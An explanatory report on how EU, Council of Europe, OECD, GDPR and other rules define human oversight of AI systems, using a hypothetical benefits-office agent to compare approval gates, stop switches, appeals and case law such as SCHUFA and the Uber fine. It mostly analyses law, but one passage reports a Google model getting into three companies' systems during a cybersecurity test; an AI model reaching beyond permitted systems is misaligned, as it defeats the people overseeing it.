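# What "human oversight" means in international and national AI rules

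## What can human oversight of an AI system mean?

Human oversight is the supervision of an AI system by people who can step in when something goes wrong. Most laws and international agreements on AI call for it in similar words, but what they require differs considerably. Some rules require a person to approve each decision before it takes effect. Others require only that a person can stop the system, that someone harmed by a decision can have it reviewed, or that a company or public authority is responsible for the damage. An organisation can do one of these things thoroughly without doing any of the others.

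The texts also differ in legal force. The EU's AI Act and General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) are binding law and apply directly to companies and public bodies. Someone who loses a benefit because an authority ignored the GDPR, for example, can go to court. A treaty binds only the states that ratify it, and those states must then give it effect at home. The main example is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, opened for signature in September 2024. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, describes it as the first international treaty of its kind. A recommendation creates no legal duty, so nobody can sue under it. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, describes its recommendations as political commitments that governments should do their best to carry out. It adopted one on AI in 2019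 and amended it in 2024. The other well-known text of this type is UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021).

Three terms from the AI Act recur throughout the debate. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. A high-risk system is one in a category, such as hiring or credit scoring, to which the Act's main duties apply.

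### A benefits office with an AI agent

Most of these rules were developed around systems that produce one output at a time, such as a credit score or a diagnosis. An AI agent instead pursues a goal over many steps, choosing and carrying out actions with software tools. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* gives a similar definition and reserves "agentic AI" for several co-ordinated agents that split up a task and work on it over longer periods. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency adds that an agent acts "within assigned permissions and constraints", which makes a form of human control part of the definition. Official usage is far from settled. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a survey of eleven regulatory instruments and industry frameworks, found that legal definitions regularly confuse what a model can do with how developers build an agent around it.

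A benefits office that receives 2,000 claims a day might give them to such an agent. The agent would take about 30 actions to decide each claim, such as opening the application, looking up tax records, writing to an employer about a missing payslip and working out the household's income. It would therefore take about 60,000 actions a day. The office could arrange human involvement in several ways.

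In design A, a clerk approves every decision before it goes out. In design B, the agent decides by itself while a supervisor watches and can halt it. In design C, the agent decides by itself and nobody watches, but a claimant who disagrees can appeal to a person.

Under design A, a single clerk working eight hours without a break would have about 14 seconds for each claim. Giving each claim five minutes would take 21 clerks, who would still approve only the decisions, not the 60,000 actions that led to them.

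### Gate and switch

People usually describe such arrangements as a loop that a person is either "in" or "on". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces "human in the loop" to three fields. In aviation, the person was there to prevent harm; in the debate on autonomous weapons, to authorise the consequential act; and in machine learning, to give feedback from which a model could learn. People now use the term without separating these three senses.

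Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that the terminology is so muddled that the same phrase covers an annotator who labels training examples and a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. They propose defining a person's role by what the person causes rather than where the person stands. A human in the loop, whom they call a gate, makes a contribution without which the process produces no decision. A human on the loop, whom they call a switch, stands outside a process that produces decisions by default, but can prevent, change or override them.

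A quick way to tell the two designs apart is to ask what happens if the person does nothing. If the clerk in design A goes home ill, no claim gets a decision and claimants wait longer. If the supervisor in design B falls asleep, all 2,000 decisions go out as usual, including any mistaken ones.

The difference between the two designs can be small in practice. Baum and Laux illustrate this with a scale of automation that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, which ranks systems by how much authority the machine has. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if a human approves. At level 6, it gives the human a limited time to object and then goes ahead. This is a small step on the scale, but for Baum and Laux it changes the person's role in kind, because the action now goes ahead if the person doesn't respond. A software update that turned "approve" into "object within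 ten minutes" would move the benefits office from design A towards design B, perhaps without anyone there noticing much change.

A person who watches a decision and deliberately lets it pass is a gate if the decision needs their sign-off to take effect, even if signing is routine. If no sign-off is needed, the person has made no causal difference to that decision. Baum and Laux still consider such watching valuable because the watcher would have stopped a bad decision, and they think much of good oversight consists of this kind of watching.

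Whether a person is in the loop depends, though, on which process is meant. The clerk in design A is in the loop for decisions, but neither approves nor can stop the 30 actions before each one. By the time a file arrives for approval, the agent has already written to the employer. Mixed designs are also possible. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, discusses a welfare eligibility system much like this one. It suggests that the system should alert a person to unclear cases, such as income records that contradict the declared income, and hand them over where necessary. A person would then be in the loop only for the cases handed over, and the agent would choose those cases.

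*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses a three-part scheme in which a person can also be "over the loop", setting objectives and reviewing overall performance. Baum and Laux would split this third role in two, because they classify the work of a human on the loop by when it happens.

### Before, during and after

In synchronous oversight, a person follows the system in real time and can intervene at once, like the supervisor in design B. In asynchronous oversight, a person reviews logs daily or weekly and corrects the system's future behaviour, for example by adjusting its settings. The distinction depends on whether the person can act before a decision takes effect, not on how much time passes. If the office held back all of the day's decisions until a supervisor had reviewed them in the evening, Baum and Laux would still call this synchronous, "with latency".

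Anticipatory oversight means setting and revising the limits on a system's actions before it acts, instead of checking each action. The office might forbid its agent to reject any claim that mentions a disability, and revisit this rule every month. Ordinary design also limits what a system can do, but Baum and Laux count limits as oversight only if they apply to a live system, fit a particular setting and, above all, can be revised in light of how the system behaves. A choice that nobody can revisit during the system's life counts as design.

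In their example of a self-driving car, the kind of oversight differs by function, so it isn't useful to ask whether the car as a whole has a human in the loop. The car asks the driver to confirm a lane change, which puts the driver in the loop for lane changes. It picks its own route around traffic unless the driver overrides it, so the driver is on the loop for routing. Emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to correct, but if the driver can adjust how sensitive the brakes are, perhaps within a range fixed by law, the driver has anticipatory influence over it.

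A supervisor who watches an AI system in real time can step in to help an individual claimant. Someone who reviews logs afterwards or sets limits in advance can only improve the process. Baum and Laux suggest that anticipatory oversight, such as setting limits in advance, may remain workable for agents that act too fast and at too large a scale for a person to watch. They propose this for further work and do not test it.

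### Position and preparedness

So far, this only describes who can affect what. According to Baum and Laux, oversight in the legal sense requires more. They define a human overseer as a person who is systematically prepared to monitor a system and intervene, who is in a position to do so, and whose role serves to reduce the system's risks substantially. An overseer must be on the loop, but many people on the loop do not meet this definition. For example, a supervisor in design B may have a stop button but no training, or no idea what a wrong decision looks like. That supervisor is in the right position but is not an overseer in this sense.

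Baum and Laux argue that clicking "approve" 2,000 times a day does not by itself make the clerk in design A an overseer, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. They read the wording of Article 22 GDPR as requiring a gate, where a person approves each decision, and Article 14 of the AI Act as requiring a prepared switch, which lets a person intervene. They think the switch can protect people better. Data protection authorities also address token approval under Article 22, which covers solely automated decisions, meaning those made without meaningful human involvement. The Spanish authority AEPD's *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* cites official guidelines warning organisations that they cannot escape the article "by fabricating human involvement".

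The same person can hold both roles. A clerk might approve claims and also monitor whether the agent is working properly overall. Baum and Laux accept this but see a conflict, since the clerk would be checking a process that the clerk also helps to run. They suggest a second, independent overseer at another level of the organisation, or software that shows the clerk where an independent benchmark gives a different result.

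The literature gives criteria for judging whether an overseer is prepared enough, but no threshold. In Langer, Dachselt and colleagues' *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar, one working group said overseers need access to the relevant information, the power to change what happens, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, which grew out of the same seminar, judge effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. The EDPS likewise calls oversight effective when it has a tangible good effect on outcomes. Meeting the working group's conditions is a different test from improving outcomes. An inspector can check an overseer's training and authority on the first day, but showing that the overseer prevents harm takes months of data on errors, and a well-prepared overseer may turn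 out to prevent very little. Baum and Laux concede that there is no agreed measure of "safe enough".

### Control or oversight?

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) draws a different distinction, between control and oversight. It adapts this from research on company boards, which separates the power to start, limit or end an action from the task of watching what others do. Control consists of operational measures taken before or during a system's operation to prevent failures. Oversight takes place afterwards, or at the level of management, policy and governance, and it detects failures, repairs them or gives people a reason to avoid the next one. The paper calls the two together "supervision" and offers a five-level maturity model for it.

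Manheim and Homewood list programmed limits, humans in the loop and shutdown procedures as forms of control. They count audits, appeals to a human reviewer, legal liability and government regulators as oversight. They also include red-teaming under oversight, although it happens before release. In red-teaming, testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Finding a weakness does not fix it, and they argue that oversight can prevent harm only if it triggers some form of control.

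Real-time monitoring is hard to classify as either oversight or control. It happens during operation, which would seem to make it control, yet Manheim and Homewood class it as "active oversight". They treat watching as oversight and the intervention that follows as control. They acknowledge that the boundaries depend partly on how one defines the system. A quality inspector at the end of a factory line, for example, can count as an outside check on the line or as a part of it, and management has to choose one description and document it.

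Applied to the benefits office, the two schemes give these results:

| Arrangement | Baum and Laux | Manheim and Homewood |
|---|---|---|
| A clerk must approve each decision (design A) | In the loop; not oversight in itself | Control |
| A supervisor watches and can halt the agent (design B) | On the loop, synchronous; oversight if the supervisor is prepared | Watching is oversight, halting is control |
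| The office limits what the agent may do and revises the limits | On the loop, anticipatory; oversight if the person responsible is prepared | Control |
| A team reads the logs each week | On the loop, asynchronous; oversight if the team is prepared | Oversight |
| Claimants can appeal to a person (design C) | Outside the scheme, if the decision has already taken effect | Oversight |

The sharpest disagreement is about design C, where a reviewer opens a file only when a claimant complains. Manheim and Homewood name appeals as a form of oversight, but Baum and Laux's overseer monitors a system while it runs, which this reviewer does not do. The positions are nearly reversed for the stop button in design B, which Baum and Laux consider central to oversight, while Manheim and Homewood classify pressing it as control.

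Design A is probably what most people picture when they hear "human oversight", but neither scheme calls it that. Usage elsewhere is looser. Mitchell and colleagues treat the human in the loop as a common approach to oversight, and even Manheim and Homewood at one point call it "ongoing oversight". So if a law requires oversight without defining it, the benefits office can't be sure which design would comply. Baum and Laux's vocabulary is better for describing what a person can do to a decision, because their test has a fairly definite answer in each case. Manheim and Homewood's is wider and includes institutions that have no direct contact with the system.

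### Appeals, responsibility and the public

Several legal requirements have little to do with a person's place in the loop. In a talk summarised by Langer and colleagues, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg listed human examination of the result "after contestation" as a form of human involvement, alongside approval, monitoring and the stop button. She added that the AI Act's concept of oversight covers only some of the forms she listed.

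Contestability is the ability of a person affected by a decision to challenge it and have it reviewed. The OECD's recommendation on AI includes it. Digital Watch's *OECD Council adopts AI recommendations* summarises the text as saying that people should be able to understand outcomes and challenge them if needed. In design C the claimant decides what a person looks at, rather than the office as in designs A and B, and the claimant may know things about the case that no supervisor could see on a screen. The weakness is that a person sees only the decisions that claimants challenge. If one claimant in fifty appeals, that is 40 of the day's 2,000 decisions. People who are ill or afraid of the authorities may never write in, and hardly anyone appeals against a payment that is too high.

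Attribution of responsibility is the rule that a person or legal entity must always be answerable for what an AI system does. It does not require anyone to monitor the system or review its decisions. The office could run its agent without a clerk, a supervisor or appeals and still satisfy the rule by accepting liability for every wrong decision. Manheim and Homewood treat accountability as separate from oversight, which can support it but does not guarantee it. The two can even conflict. An office that adds a clerk to oversee the agent has someone to blame, and Gaube and colleagues warn of arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. The EDPS similarly says that adding a human should not become a way to deflect accountability for the system's decisions.

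Finally, public oversight is supervision by society and its institutions, including regulators, courts, parliaments, auditors and the press. It usually covers the whole scheme rather than a single claim. A parliament might ask whether the office should use an agent for this work at all, which no clerk or supervisor has the authority to decide. Ordinary users can also take part. In another talk at the seminar that Langer and colleagues report, the computer scientist Motahhare Eslami described "everyday oversight", in which users investigate and document harmful behaviour by algorithms, often finding harms that formal audits had missed. For example, claimants might compare their letters from the benefits office and find that the agent has been rejecting everyone with two part-time jobs.

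## What does the EU AI Act require?

The AI Act requires human oversight only for high-risk systems. Article 14 requires the provider to build a system that people can oversee, and Article 26 requires the deployer to choose those people and equip them for the job. Neither article requires a person to approve each decision, except in a few biometric uses. The EU postponed both articles in July 2026, so neither applies yet.

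### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

The current text, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, has five paragraphs. Paragraph 1 contains the basic duty, which is that providers must design and develop high-risk systems, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. This requirement applies to the product itself. A company that sold a benefits agent without a screen where a supervisor could follow its work would probably breach it, however good the agent's decisions were.

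Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. The provider has to consider both normal use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. For the benefits agent, such misuse might include an office switching off the alerts to save time.

Under paragraph 3, the amount of oversight depends on the system's risks, level of autonomy and context. The provider can build measures into the system before release, "when technically feasible", identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the provider might design the system to hold back every rejection until the evening, or instruct the deployer to check 50 decisions a day by hand.

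Paragraph 4 lists what the overseers must be able to do. The provider has to supply the system in such a way that they can, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias, especially where the system gives information or recommendations for human decisions;
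- (c) interpret the output correctly, with the tools available;
- (d) decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in its operation, or bring it to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar.

Only (d) and (e) give the overseer any power over the system. In design B, where the agent decides alone while a supervisor watches, (d) would let the supervisor reverse one claimant's rejection, and (e) would let them stop the agent for all claimants. Whatever paragraph 3 permits, in practice the provider can't leave all of this to the deployer, because a safe stop has to be built into the system.

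Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in camera footage with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

The double check does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these fields can lead to someone being detained, so the exception may remove the check where it matters most. Article 26 restores some protection when police use such a system on recorded material to search for a suspect. They may not take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on its output, and they generally need authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority within 48 hours.

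### What the wording leaves open

Under paragraph 4, the provider must ensure that overseers are "enabled" to notice errors and stop the system, but Article 14 does not oblige them to do so in any given case. The benefits office could issue all 2,000 of its daily decisions without anyone looking at one, provided that a suitably equipped supervisor could have intervened. This fits Baum and Laux's reading of the article as calling for a means of intervention to be ready, rather than for human approval of each decision. The duty also applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider can argue that one of the five abilities matters less for its system, and the article sets no standard for judging that argument.

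The article also does not define "effectively". Overseers could be judged by how well prepared they are, as the list of abilities in paragraph 4 suggests, or by whether they reduce risk, as paragraph 2 suggests. But paragraph 2 requires only that oversight "aim" to reduce risk, which helps the provider if a well-prepared overseer prevents little.

The Act also leaves unclear whether anyone must watch in real time. Paragraph 1 covers the whole period a system is in use, which for a benefits agent may be years. A team that reads the logs every Friday oversees the agent during that period, but it can't stop Monday's decisions from taking effect. The power to "reverse" an output in point (d) suggests that later correction can count. The stop button in point (e), however, is more useful to someone who is watching at the time.

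### The deployer's duty

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A clerk who needs a manager's permission to halt the agent would therefore be a doubtful choice. Design C, in which the agent decides alone and claimants can appeal, would fall short because the office has assigned nobody to oversee the agent while it runs. (Article 86 of the Act separately gives some people a right to an explanation of a decision.)

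Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. The duty to suspend use is the closest these two articles come to requiring someone to press the stop button.

Article 26 does not specify how many overseers a deployer needs or how many decisions one person may supervise. It expressly leaves the deployer free to organise its resources when carrying out the oversight measures the provider has indicated. A benefits office could assign one competent supervisor to 2,000 claims a day, and an inspector who thought this was too many would have to argue from general words such as "support" and "effectively".

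Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) conclude in *Better together?* that the Act's oversight rules only partly support making decisions fairer by correcting bias, making someone accountable and allowing for empathy. The causes they name include how the Act divides duties between provider and deployer, and its lack of rules on how an organisation should arrange oversight and how long it should last. They also warn that transparency can make people rely on a system too much. If so, the interpretation tools in point (c) could worsen the bias described in point (b).

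### From the 2019 guidelines to the Act

The requirement goes back to non-binding ethics guidelines published in 2019 by an independent expert group that the European Commission appointed. One of their seven requirements for trustworthy AI is "human agency and oversight". The Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* page lists three ways to achieve oversight: "human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, and human-in-command approaches". Human-in-command means authority over the system as a whole, including whether to use it at all.

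Article 14 doesn't use the terms human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop or human-in-command, but it includes elements of each. The double check on biometric matches is a human-in-the-loop measure, and the override and stop button are human-on-the-loop measures. The power to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system resembles human-in-command, but only for a single case. Managers and politicians still decide whether a benefits office should have an agent at all.

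The purpose of oversight changed more than its methods did. As Corrêa and colleagues point out, the guidelines linked oversight to human autonomy, whereas Article 14 directs it at risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A claimant whose claim the agent correctly rejects might still object that no human took part if oversight is meant to protect autonomy, but would have much less ground for complaint if it is meant to reduce risk.

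### The new timetable

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or "Digital Omnibus on AI", entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the main high-risk rules were due to start. It sets new dates for them, including Articles 14 and 26:

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems with a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment or public benefits | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
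| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The EU said it postponed the rules because technical standards were late and national authorities were slow to be set up. If a system was already on the market or in service before the relevant date, the rules apply only once its design changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A benefits office that started using its agent in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years without complying with Article 14, if the design stayed much the same. An agent that received a new underlying model every few months might lose this grace period early.

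The amendment did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26. The European Commission's online edition marks each passage that the amendment added or altered, and it marks none in Article 14. The amendment did change the rules around Article 14, mostly for products. The Commission can now limit Article 14 and neighbouring requirements where product law already gives equivalent protection, and it must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. The high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to machinery, and the Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to machinery law. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, by the law firm White & Case, adds that a narrower definition of "safety component" brings fewer systems into the high-risk category.

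The amendment also weakened a general duty to train staff. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support their employees' knowledge of AI, but need not guarantee any particular level. Article 26 still requires the people who oversee a high-risk system to have the "necessary competence".

### When is an AI agent high-risk?

The Act has no separate category for AI agents. *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an answer on the European Commission's help site, explains that the Act's general definitions of AI systems and models cover them. An agent that qualifies as a high-risk system must meet the high-risk requirements.

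Whether a stand-alone system is high-risk depends on its provider's intended purpose. Annex III lists high-risk purposes in eight areas, including employment, education and policing. Autonomy affects how much oversight a high-risk system needs under Article 14, but it does not make a system high-risk. *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents*, by the industry foundation AAIF, gives the example of an agent that summarises internal documents, which may be subject to few requirements under the Act. The same agent may become high-risk if a company connects it to hiring records and asks it to rank applicants.

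The benefits agent is easy to classify as high-risk because Annex III includes systems that assess eligibility for essential public benefits or that grant or deny them. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that human involvement does not change a system's purpose, and that a provider can't take a system out of the high-risk category simply by requiring such involvement. Design A, in which a clerk approves every decision, therefore falls under Article 14, as does design B.

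Systems that do only minor work, such as a narrow procedural task or preparation for a human assessment, can be exempt. In the draft's examples, software could qualify if it flags incomplete forms or shows a benefits official the relevant legal provisions, but not if it recommends a decision on a particular claim. Any system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates personal aspects such as their economic situation, could not qualify.

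An office might try to use these exemptions by dividing its agent into modules, one to open applications, another to look up tax records and a third to work out incomes. The draft guidelines prevent this by treating linked components as a single system when together they serve a high-risk purpose, and they mention agentic AI by name. They are less clear about a component that does harmless work inside a larger agentic system. One passage preserves the exemption for functions that are "genuinely separable", while another appears to deny it to any part of an agentic system. Preserving the exemption for separable functions makes more sense, since otherwise a tool that detects duplicate files would become high-risk because of the software around it.

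It is harder to tell who the provider of a general-purpose agent is. Suppose the office buys an agent that can do almost any office work and uses it to decide claims. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reasons that the user of such a tool determines its purpose and may therefore take on the provider's obligations. The office would then have to meet the design requirements of Article 14 for a product it did not build. The European Commission's draft puts more weight on the seller's conduct. Under the draft, if the seller's contracts and advertising present the agent as suitable for almost anything and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the agent is high-risk from the start and the seller is responsible. A disclaimer in the terms of service isn't enough if the sales material promotes such uses.

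Under the amended Act, a seller whose customer becomes the provider in this way must normally help the customer, for instance by disclosing known failure modes and giving access for testing. But this duty does not apply if the seller clearly specified that nobody should turn the product into a high-risk system. An office that ignored such a warning could be fully responsible for the stop button without having a right under this rule to the seller's help in building it.

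The draft guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. EPD's *Intentionality Unlocked*, an analysis of the draft, expects the final version by the end of 2026. The draft covers only which systems are high-risk, and guidelines on what Articles 14 and 26 require in practice are still to come.

### Agents beyond the reach of Article 14

Many agents fall outside Article 14. Agents that write software, book travel or answer a company's email usually have purposes that Annex III does not list, even if they work for days with nobody watching. Other parts of the Act may still apply, such as the ban on harmful manipulation and the transparency rules for systems that interact with people. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must also manage systemic risks, and a model's autonomy and use of tools can count towards placing it in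 that group. None of these rules requires the company using an agent to appoint someone to oversee it.

Two of the Commission's advisory groups, one on science and one on ethics, have proposed criteria that would go further than the Act. DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026) reports that on 16 November 2026 they called for "meaningful human oversight". They also want stronger safeguards for deployments that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse. By that standard, an agent with permission to delete a company's records might need close oversight even if the Act does not list its purpose as high-risk.

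Some people have doubted whether the Act covers agents, because it defines an AI system as one that generates "outputs", and an agent also acts. *Agents and the EU Act*, by the security software company Netskope, recounts that a lawmaker raised this problem and was told at a hearing months later that the Act does cover agents. Netskope objects that the Commission never gave an opinion on whether actions are outputs, but notes that recent analyses treat agents as AI systems.

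That conclusion seems right. The definition gives an open list of outputs, including "decisions that can influence physical or virtual environments", and an agent's choice to send a letter easily fits this. The 2026 amendment also supports it, adding a list of types of AI system for the bodies that certify them, in which one entry includes "Agentic AI". The list creates no duties, but it would be odd to have certifiers for systems that the Act did not cover. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) likewise assumes that the Act covers agents, but concludes that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements.

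The interpretation of "output" could still limit the overseer's powers under Article 14. Point (d) lets the overseer override or reverse an output. If only the final decision on a claim counts as an output, point (d) does not cover the letter that the agent sent to an employer along the way. The overseer would have to rely on point (e), which covers the system's operation but only lets them intervene in it or halt it. The Commission has not addressed this, and it describes its thinking on agents as "only preliminary".

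Agents that are still in testing are harder to fit into the Act. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes how a Google model got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. The legal researcher Gianmarco Gori told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a product reaches the market or enters service, so experts disagree about what regulators can do before then. The Commission answers that providers of advanced models must manage risks, including loss of control, from the start of a large training run until the model is retired. That duty falls on the model's developer and does not depend on Article 14, which would apply only if the model were part of a high-risk system.

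## When must a person decide, and when is a right to challenge enough?

The AI Act requires oversight based on a system's purpose, whether or not a person makes the final decision. Under European data protection law, the rules depend on whether a person plays a meaningful part in the decision. If nobody does, the organisation needs a special legal ground for the decision and must usually let the person affected challenge it. Otherwise, the ordinary rules on personal data apply. Some newer laws let people challenge an outcome whenever software had a real influence on it, even if a person made the decision.

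*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the data protection approach to a French law of January 1978, which barred courts from assessing someone's behaviour solely by automated processing. An EU directive of 1995 extended the idea to other decisions, and the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, kept it in Article 22.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions about a person that are based solely on automated processing and have legal effects for that person or affect them in a similarly significant way. Refusing a social benefit has a legal effect. The preamble's two examples of similarly significant effects are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. Most targeted advertising does not affect people significantly enough to be covered.

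An organisation may take such a decision only in one of three situations:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it;
- the person has given explicit consent.

An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least allow the person to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. An organisation that relies on a law must follow the safeguards in that law. Article 22 requires these to be suitable but doesn't list them, although the preamble suggests much the same safeguards as for a contract or consent. If the decision uses sensitive data, such as health records, the organisation also needs explicit consent or a substantial public interest with a basis in law.

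Article 22 gives people a "right not to be subject to" such decisions, and that wording led to a long argument about whether they have to invoke it. If they did, a benefits office could automate every decision until a claimant objected. As Rijo recounts, the EU's data protection authorities read the article in 2017 as a prohibition, so an organisation needs one of the three grounds from the first decision. The EU Court of Justice took the same view in 2023.

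The benefits office has no contract with its claimants, and consent means little from someone who needs the money to pay rent, so the office would need a statute before it could let its agent decide alone. It would need one for design C, where claimants can only appeal. It would also need one for design B, where a supervisor watches and can halt the agent, because a supervisor who lets a claim pass without looking at it has taken no part in that decision. Design A avoids Article 22 if the clerk's approval is meaningful.

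Baum and Laux read Article 22 as requiring a person to decide before a decision takes effect. This fits the default rule, but there are exceptions where the organisation has a recognised reason for automation. The system may then decide alone and a person need only be available afterwards, so a right to challenge the decision usually replaces the requirement that a person make it.

### What counts as taking part?

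Under the guidelines the data protection authorities adopted in 2017, a person who routinely applies a system's output without influencing the result does not count as human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

California has written a similar idea into its new rules on automated decisions, which apply from 1 January 2027 to larger businesses and those that trade heavily in personal data. The rules define "human involvement" as requiring a reviewer who knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews and analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has authority to make or change the decision (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). The clerk in design A might be well trained and have full authority, but would fail the second requirement, because nobody can analyse a household's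 income in the 14 seconds available for each claim.

Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) proposes a "presumption of automation by default", meaning that the organisation should treat the system as though it decided alone. The EDPS offers this as practical advice, not as an interpretation of the law. Its example is a tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers still decided whether to charge or release a suspect, but they frequently followed the rating.

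Frequent agreement is weak evidence by itself, though. If a tool is right 95 times in 100, a careful officer will agree with it about as often as a careless one. Better evidence would be how long the officers spent on each case, what else they read and what they did when the rating was wrong.

The largest penalty under Article 22 so far came from a simpler case. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for how it blocked drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers when they suspected fraud or when customer ratings were too low. Drivers lost their Uber income while blocked, and the block could become permanent if their ratings stayed low. These counted as automated decisions because no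 human intervened in making them, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice by the French authority that received the original complaint.

Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. Reuters' *Netherlands* (2026) quotes a company spokesperson saying that Uber's policies include human reviews and ways for drivers to dispute decisions. The Dutch authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said in Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) that a human should have reviewed the decisions first. These statements partly concern different things, because a review that a driver requests after losing access may be a good safeguard but does not involve a person in the decision to block the account. Such a review helps the company under Article 22 only if it can also rely on one of the three exceptions.

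### SCHUFA and the score behind the decision

Several organisations often contribute to one decision. SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, calculates the probability that someone will repay a debt and sells this score to banks and other businesses. In case C-634/21 before the EU Court of Justice, a lender had refused a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The loan applicant asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had used them. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

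The Court rejected that argument on 7 December 2023. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability, which SCHUFA did by profiling, with no person involved. The German court had reported that lenders almost always refused applicants with a poor score, so the score itself significantly affected the applicant. When a lender "draws strongly" on a score, the agency that produces it has already made an automated decision.

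The Court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the automated decision, the applicant would have to ask the lender how the score was produced, and the lender generally wouldn't know. SCHUFA would know, but would owe no explanation under the rules on automated decisions. The Court left the German court to decide whether national law validly authorised the scoring.

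The SCHUFA case shows a limit of asking whether a person approved the decision. A loan officer may have had to sign every refusal, but nobody was in the loop for the score that determined the outcome. Baum and Laux accept that their causal analysis cannot establish whether a score legally counts as a decision.

The ruling could affect the benefits office if the tax authority sent it a fraud score for each claimant and clerks rejected nearly everyone with a high score. The tax authority might then have taken an automated decision without corresponding with any claimant. It is less clear how far the reasoning applies when the same organisation produces the score and makes the final decision, because the office would then hold all the information and the gap that worried the Court would be smaller. The Court also gave no figure for "strongly". Following a score in almost all cases is enough,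 but it is less clear whether the ruling covers a clerk who departs from it one time in five.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria and the right to reasons

A person who wants to contest an automated decision needs to know what it was based on. The GDPR requires organisations to disclose "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the Court explained this phrase in case C-203/22 on 27 February 2025. In that case, an Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found the customer's finances too weak. The customer spent years trying to find out the reasons for that assessment.

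The Court held that the agency had to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer could understand which personal data it used and how. A formula, an algorithm or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because an ordinary person could not follow it. The Court suggested that it could be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result. For example, the benefits office might tell a claimant that it would have approved the claim if the monthly income on file had been €150 lower.

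Trade secrets do not justify refusing outright to give an explanation. An organisation that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation.

### The United Kingdom reverses the default

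The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 received royal assent on 19 June 2025 and, according to Rijo, replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026.

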